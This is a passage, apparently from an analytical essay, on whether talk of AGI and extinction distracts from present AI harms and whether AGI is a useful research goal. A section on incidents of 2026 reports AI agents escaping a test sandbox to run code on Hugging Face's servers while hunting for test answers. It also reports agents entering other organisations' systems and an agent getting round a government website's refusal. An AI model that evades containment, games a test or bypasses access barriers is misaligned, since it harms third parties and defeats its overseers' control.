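The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. After reading about extinction, people thought that harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they happened. Distraction would naturally take this form, because a biased hiring program looks minor beside human extinction. The adjusted p-value narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. But the effect disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random for each kind of outcome. Hoes and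 Gilardi call the results for impact mixed and say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and rather more cautious than their article's title.

The LessWrong post about complements goes further, concluding from this research that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that conclusion. A participant can rate every risk ten out of ten, so a rating scale doesn't force a choice between risks the way limited time forces a legislature to choose between bills. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years.

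The experiments also left out part of what the critics object to. Hanna and Bender worry at least as much about *promises* of AGI as about threats. Someone who expects AGI to fix the climate might well lose interest in emissions, but the headlines in the existential group contained no such promise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts.

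Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. This may be why the public is hard to distract from present problems. People become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners against extinction have a reason to talk about present harms as well. We can infer little from this about ministers and the heads of foundations, who hear the arguments in different settings and have budgets to divide.

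### Laws, hearings and grants

*Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 the question of extinction had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that the editors of Nature had urged everyone to stop talking about it. The editors argued that such talk encourages countries to race, which helps companies attract investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives dominate the debate.

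Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into its premises and test each one. For every supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose sharply, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. AI executives have a lot of influence on policy, but tobacco and energy executives gained theirs by playing risks down.

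Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence about lawmaking mostly from the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 did emphasise extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to national governments.

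They also cite evidence that charities kept funding work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about AI causing human extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Their evidence does rule out the strongest version of the claim, in which worries about AGI leave nothing for other concerns. But it can't rule out some displacement, for the same reason that the committee's schedule couldn't. Interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT, so grants and laws on present harms might have grown even faster without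 the talk of extinction. In California, Newsom's veto shows that he wasn't distracted, but legislators had already spent months drafting, amending and passing the bill.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, while one worried about superintelligence might think this a waste of effort.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, and the critics Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate it. State laws cover many present harms, so if the ban had become law for that reason, talk of AGI would have very directly displaced action on present problems. But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and its supporters also had other reasons, such as sparing companies from fifty different sets of rules.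 To show that promises of AGI made the difference, someone would have to find legislators who voted for the ban but would have opposed it without those promises.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether talk of AGI displaces other subjects in legislatures or newsrooms. Coxon's resignation might make one possible, because it set off a sudden burst of interest in extinction that had little to do with any change in deepfakes or hiring software. A researcher could count the hours legislators spent on those two subjects, and the articles newspapers ran about them, in the weeks before and after the resignation, then compare the change with that for an unrelated subject such as housing. If coverage of deepfakes fell but coverage of housing didn't, that would suggest extinction had displaced deepfakes. A rise in deepfake coverage would suggest instead that interest in extinction draws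 attention to deepfakes too.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2023, critics could contrast harms that were already happening with the speculative danger of people losing control of AI. By 2026, companies had briefly lost control of some AI agents, and this had harmed other organisations.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)* (Blanc, 2026) reports that investigators found the agents were looking for the test's model answers instead of solving the exercise. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and attributes the attack mainly to an attempt to understand how the scoring software worked. On either account, the agents were focused on the test and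 were not hostile to Hugging Face. OpenAI called the episode a warning shot for itself and for the world.

TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* describes other cases, in which Anthropic's agents entered the systems of three organisations during security tests because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found a fourth case. In June, an Australian government website refused some data to an experimental OpenAI agent that was collecting health statistics, and the agent found a way round the barrier. The information was aggregate and the agent apparently took no personal records, but Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident very serious. Blanc reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging more than 80 losses of control during tests. No court has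 yet ruled on the allegations.

Unauthorised access to a computer is clearly a present harm. It is also a small example of what researchers worried about AGI had warned of, because the agents pursued a goal past limits that their makers thought they had set. So at least part of the work on loss of control no longer competes with work on present harms, because it addresses one.

Mensch argues that the companies were careless. In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors, and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* reports that he said systems with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that he wanted companies to concentrate on containing and monitoring them. By October he was blaming the incidents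 on poor design and supervision rather than on any ability of the agents to act independently of their developers.

Other critics could add that words such as "rogue" and "escape" help the companies. The review of research on how people humanise AI warns that organisations may overstate a system's independence and so hide the human decisions behind it. Saying that an agent "escaped" draws public attention to the agent and away from the company that connected hundreds of hacking programs to a badly sealed network.

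This is a good reason to choose words carefully and to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't make the danger less real. When a car's brakes fail because a mechanic skipped an inspection, the mechanic is negligent and the car is also out of control. If two of the best-funded laboratories in the world can't reliably contain today's agents, their carelessness is a reason to worry more about stronger ones. In February Mensch called the extreme risks fiction, but by September he was recommending containment and monitoring, which the people he had accused of distraction also want. He and they still disagree about whether companies should slow down.

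The incidents fall well short of supporting the predictions of extinction that people attach to them. In September, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Blanc reports that by mid-November Christiano's one-year figure was closer to 10%, and that he gave roughly even odds if laboratories raced ahead without outside checks. Because of that condition, the even odds aren't directly comparable with the earlier 15%. Christiano describes the numbers as subjective judgements. A break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that containment fails, but the loss of human control over the world would take many further steps, which critics can still call speculative.

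The overlap between present and future dangers also covers only some of the critics' concerns. Stopping an AI agent from breaking into a government website helps with both, but it does nothing for a newspaper that is losing readers to AI summaries or a town whose electricity goes to a data centre. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year, it still has to decide how much of that bill to devote to those problems and how much to runaway agents.

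## Whether AGI is a useful goal for research and companies

Several AI companies now treat AGI as an organising goal, a shared aim that a field or company uses to choose projects, measure progress and attract people and money. The Moon landing served much the same purpose. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the decade ended, and engineers could settle arguments by asking whether a design helped to do that.

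A good organising goal should help people choose between projects and measure their progress. It should also bring separate groups together and make its underlying values clear. The Moon landing meets all four criteria fairly well. The goal was clear even to critics who wanted the money spent on schools and hospitals instead.

### How AGI does on the four tests

A laboratory can't use AGI as a goal to choose between projects until it picks a definition. Suppose its director has enough chips to build either a model that remembers its users for months or one that reads X-rays, but not both. Without a definition, she can call either project a step towards AGI. Memory is the obvious choice by Hendrycks and colleagues' score, because it was GPT-5's weakest area. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, she would have to work out which model could take over more paid work.

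Progress is hard to check for the same reason. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) say a goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They think OpenAI's definition isn't assessable, because testing a system against it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. The psychometric definition does better, because its ten scores show where a system falls short. But outsiders have no such way to check OpenAI's estimate that it is about 80% of the way to AGI.

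AGI is more useful as a goal for attracting money and people. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Microsoft entered a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 partly to pay for work on AGI, and that investors later valued the company at $300 billion in a deal with the same stated purpose. The goal is less effective at uniting researchers, since 77% of those in the AAAI survey did not put pursuing AGI first. The companies that do share the goal mostly compete with one another.

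As a goal, AGI is weakest on values, meaning the reasons for wanting it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that researchers take the value of general intelligence for granted without proving it, and asks research programmes and funders to explain why they want it. A funder might answer that a general system could help with diseases nobody has studied yet, or that it would make a lot of money. Those answers would lead to different projects, but a funder who names only "AGI" as the goal doesn't have to choose between them.

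### AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AGI with the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The bomb was a good milestone because a nuclear explosion was a clear sign of success and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They think AGI lacks both advantages.

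They argue that nobody will be able to observe AGI's arrival, because every kind of definition has a flaw. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, describe a system's effect on the world, which laboratory tests can't settle. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require human-like understanding or reasoning, which researchers can't easily detect. Most rely on benchmarks, which companies can learn to beat without making anything useful.

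Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AGI will not have an immediate effect, because people take decades to put a new technology to use. Electricity and computers spread slowly because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year. If AI spreads at a similar speed, a lead of a few months over China matters little. A declaration of AGI would also give businesses and governments no new reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to test AI products carefully before relying on them, and governments to help organisations adopt AI safely instead of funding a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

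Narayanan and Kapoor's account of danger has held up less well. They distinguish capability, how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, its ability to change its surroundings, and they argue that people decide how much power a system has. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access that nobody had meant to give them. A system that is good enough at hacking can turn capability into power by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people supplied the hacking tools and the insecure environment. They could also point out that the break-in happened before OpenAI claimed that the AGI era had begun, so waiting for AGI would have been a poor way to decide when to worry.

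They do accept that AI might one day improve itself rapidly, and they want an early warning system for it. A definition of AGI can't provide one, because a system might qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of research, is closer to what they want, although METR's experience shows how hard it is to measure.

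But a goal doesn't have to be a milestone. Doctors, for example, pursue health without expecting to achieve it once and for all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the writer Jasmine Sun similarly treats AGI as an aspiration for the AI community in *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news. An aspiration can still guide people's work, but a company that treats AGI as one can't sensibly announce that it has achieved it.

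### Six traps

The critique that Mitchell co-wrote, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Its lead author is Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The paper describes six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People who use the same word can easily assume they share a goal, and then nobody argues about what the goal should be. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus" and find it in press articles that discuss AGI as though everyone agreed on its meaning. Fairness researchers, by contrast, now accept that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and that people choose between them partly on moral grounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers another explanation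 for the confusion over AGI, which is that rivals know the meaning is in dispute and use the dispute to their advantage. Altman, for instance, questioned whether the term was useful while his company was raising money on the promise of AGI.

A vague goal also makes bad science easier, a problem the paper calls "supercharging bad science". Suppose researchers test a new model that is no better than the old one on 20 independent measures of general intelligence, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one shows an improvement is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AGI is the aim, they can present whichever measure improved as the one they set out to test. The paper's own example is a group that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", but using an everyday word for a human faculty doesn't establish that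 the model has anything similar.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains political or ethical choices. One example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter had mathematical reasons for favouring simple environments. But a hospital ward takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so it counts for almost nothing on this measure, and someone who wanted AI to help nurses would choose different weights.

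In a "goal lottery", researchers pursue a goal because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once were widely available. Researchers also compete for top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring them fame and money even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. The paper suggests that Chollet's ARC tests may have become another such leaderboard, and the fuss over Astra's two scores somewhat supports this. But Goertzel and Legg took up AGI when it brought them mockery and very little funding, so incentives can't explain their choice, though incentives may explain why so many companies have since adopted the goal.

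Developers take on "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term resembles technical debt, which programmers use for a quick fix that creates more work later. A hospital that buys a general assistant may discover that nobody has tested it on drug doses, because its maker never decided that it was for hospitals. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many kinds of task to coping with data the model has never seen, and criticizes most researchers for not saying which they want.

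The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving affected communities and experts from other fields out of the choice of goals. For example, image-recognition software was still mistaking Black people for gorillas more than eight years after the problem was discovered. The paper argues that the pursuit of AGI makes exclusion worse because its promoters promise to replace experts in every field but rarely consult them, and because few organisations outside the big companies can afford the computing power. Since then, Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind team have at least begun to borrow from psychology.

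Most of these examples concern AI research in general. The mistake about gorillas dates from 2015, long before the current enthusiasm for AGI, and researchers would chase leaderboards even if nobody had coined the term. The paper therefore makes a better case that the traps exist than that pursuing AGI makes them worse. It is most convincing when it argues that the goal is vague, because a researcher who aims at AGI can count an improvement at chess as progress, while one who aims to reduce errors in reading X-rays can't.

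### Whether a better definition would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers adopt specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This could mean spreading computing power over a range of projects instead of putting most of it into AGI. They accept that something like the climate crisis might call for a shared goal.

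They then consider an opponent who agrees about the traps but thinks a better definition of AGI would avoid them. This opponent can point to Morris and colleagues' levels, which separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and could become an open standard like the one for self-driving cars. They concede that such work helps and that they can't rule out further improvements.

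Its first reply is that a single grand goal conflicts with the call for specific and varied goals. That will persuade only someone who already accepts the recommendations. A shared goal also needn't prevent variety. Cancer researchers all want to defeat cancer, but they work on thousands of separate projects. LeCun and OpenAI are both trying to reach human-level AI by quite different routes. The conflict becomes serious when one approach gets most of the money and chips, but then the problem is concentration, which could happen under any goal.

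The reply about hype is stronger. The words "general" and "intelligence" raise such high expectations that people will use them to demand power and resources, however carefully researchers define them. The launch of Astra supports this, since people cited ARC Prize's test as proof of an AGI era despite the organization's careful definition.

The paper proposes that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says that it wants AGI to benefit everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways to check whether a technology helps people. They are right, but each of these measures a particular benefit to particular people, such as whether patients recover faster. The overall goal is useful only once someone breaks it into specific ones, and the same is true of AGI. The paper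 therefore makes a good case against AGI as the goal of the whole field, but a much weaker one against a single laboratory that chooses AGI, defines it, and reports its results against that definition.

Other papers give AGI a less central role. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature because researchers should first develop the intermediate abilities it would depend on. It calls this position "not anti-AGI" but "anti-shortcut". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes building groups of specialised systems and using AGI as a reference point for how broad their combined abilities should be. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) prefers to treat AGI as a contested area of research that no "winning" company can declare finished.

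### The case for the goal

Goertzel has long argued that general intelligence differs in kind from skill at one task, so improving narrow programs one by one will never produce it. Better chess programs, for example, did not improve translation programs. If he is right, researchers won't reach general intelligence unless some of them aim for it. Hassabis and Legg took that view when they co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

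An ambitious aim can also attract talented people. This was probably true of DeepMind at the start, when it was an unknown company with no product. The effect is harder to judge now that AI companies offer very high salaries, because nobody can tell how many of their researchers would have come for the aim alone.

Once people have joined, the goal may keep them working through years without a result they can sell. DeepMind lost money for most of its first decade, but it kept its staff and Google kept funding it. This persistence can give a good idea time to work, but it can also keep people working on a bad one long after they should have dropped it. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules. He and his team worked on it for decades without producing general intelligence.

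One argument for AGI as a goal is that it gives researchers a reason to prefer general methods. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, only for simpler, more general methods that make better use of growing computing power to outperform them. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A team that only wants to win at Go may be tempted to program in the advice of Go masters, but that advice is useless for everything else, so a team that wants AGI has a reason to avoid it.

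### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Fortune (2026) reports that AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, that over 3 million researchers use it, and that Hassabis offers it as proof of what AI can do for science.

Both supporters and critics of AGI as a goal can cite AlphaFold, because it came from DeepMind, which aims to build AGI, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. Its designers were working on a narrow problem, predicting the shapes of proteins, that a contest called CASP had set since 1994. Every two years the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and then score the teams' predictions. This gave the designers a specific problem to work on and a way to measure their progress, and it let rival laboratories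 compare their methods. Such a goal would satisfy Blili-Hamelin and colleagues.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes endless problems with no pattern, whereas real tasks have a lot in common. A model that learns to read well, for example, can use the skill in both law and medicine. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best at everything, which most definitions of AGI don't require. Their argument about limited resources is better, because a model that has to learn to fold laundry has less capacity left for proteins.

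Hassabis and Musk have objected that this group confuses "general" with "universal". Hassabis considers the human brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little time, memory or data and can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, and neither settles whether a laboratory should build one model or several.

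They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't. Researchers would measure how fast it learned, which is easier to test than performance at most of the world's paid work. But they don't define "useful", so the values behind their goal are unclear too. They also think this goal is a reason to work on world models, which LeCun's company is developing.

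A rough test of whether DeepMind's larger ambition helped is to compare it with David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which specialises in proteins without that ambition. Baker's group entered the same contests as DeepMind in 2018 and 2020 and did less well. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach, the group released a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold. DeepMind may have won because its goal had attracted exceptional people, but it also had far more computing power, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

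### Mathematics and programming

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, reaching the gold-medal standard.

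Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI trained a special version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and gave it hand-made strategies for choosing which answers to submit. That model finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI's later o3 model reached gold-medal level on the same problems without those strategies. Two years on, Astra's score on FrontierMath and its strength in software engineering continue the pattern.

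These results support Sutton's argument about methods. They are weaker evidence for AGI as a goal, because companies trained these models heavily on mathematics and code. Even a company with no interest in AGI would have had good reason to build a model that writes code, since programmers are excellent customers. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and think it is compatible with their position. As computing power grows, engineers will need less knowledge of proteins, but they will still gain by concentrating on them.

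Mistral comes closest to being a company that builds general-purpose language models without aiming for AGI. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, rejects AGI as a goal. Mistral's models have not led the field, but this is weak evidence that the goal matters, because Mistral has only a small fraction of OpenAI's money and its chief scientist expects AGI soon.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from its beginning in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The main changes were these:

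| Date | Who would decide, and how | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The announcement gave no test | OpenAI offered a licence for "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, reported December 2024 | OpenAI's board, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel would verify it | Revenue sharing, some exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to research methods |
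| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |

The profit threshold was odder than many reports suggested, because OpenAI's systems only had to have the *ability* to generate the profits, so the company could in principle have declared AGI before earning them. The Deep View explains that $100 billion was roughly the maximum that OpenAI owed its first investors, and that Microsoft's share was $93 billion. The threshold makes sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could pay what it owed, but it makes very little sense as a definition of intelligence. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, and that one source said Microsoft would get everything developed by 2030 whether or not it counted as AGI. The contract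 was never public.

OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it, so the two companies needed a neutral judge. Microsoft (2025) announced a panel of experts to verify AGI on 28 October, but the new terms made the panel's judgement less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

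The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that nobody had published the panel's members or criteria. Neither company's chief executive seemed fond of the concept of AGI. Satya Nadella had said earlier that year that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to claim an AGI milestone. Altman and Pachocki were by then talking about a more specific target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though they also put off defining that.

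In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) published revised terms under which OpenAI would make payments until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract supports that inference.

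Microsoft and OpenAI had strong reasons to define "AGI" precisely. They tried a profit figure and then a panel, and finally settled for dates and a cap. This is good evidence that AGI makes a poor condition in a contract, although the companies also had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and the new terms let it do so. It is weaker evidence about research, where a goal can be useful even if it is too vague for a contract. A charity can spend decades looking for a cure for dementia even if experts might disagree about whether it has found one. Nobody can say whether the AGI clause helped research by attracting Microsoft's money or hindered it by causing years of argument, because there is no similar partnership without such a clause to compare it with.

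### A study that would come closer

A public research funder could run a fairer test. It would choose 40 AI teams, match them in 20 pairs by size, experience and subject, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair would work towards AGI, using a definition fixed in advance. The other team would choose several specific goals, each with its own test. Both would get the same money and computing power for perhaps eight years. Judges who didn't know which team had which task would then decide which had done more valuable work, using criteria published at the start. These might include whether other people could reproduce the results, and how many people were using the team's tools two years later.

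If the goal made no difference, one kind of team or the other would win at least 15 of the 20 pairs only about 4% of the time, so a result that lopsided would be hard to attribute to luck. The judges' criteria would still involve value judgments, and a funder who cared mainly about surprising discoveries might rank the same teams differently from one who cared about patients. Publishing several rankings would therefore be more honest than presenting one as the only ranking.

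A cheaper experiment could test whether the goal attracts talent. A laboratory could write two advertisements for the same job at the same salary, one mentioning AGI and the other describing a specific problem, and show each person one at random. It could then compare how many people applied and how well they did in a blind interview.

A serious weakness of the larger study is that teams with specific goals could use models built by AGI companies, and so benefit from the goal they were supposed to do without. Even if the funder restricted every team to models that existed when the study began, those models would have come from the same companies. A few million dollars per team also can't reproduce the effects of a company spending billions. The study could show whether AGI is a better aim for an ordinary research group, but perhaps not whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have achieved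 as much without that aim.
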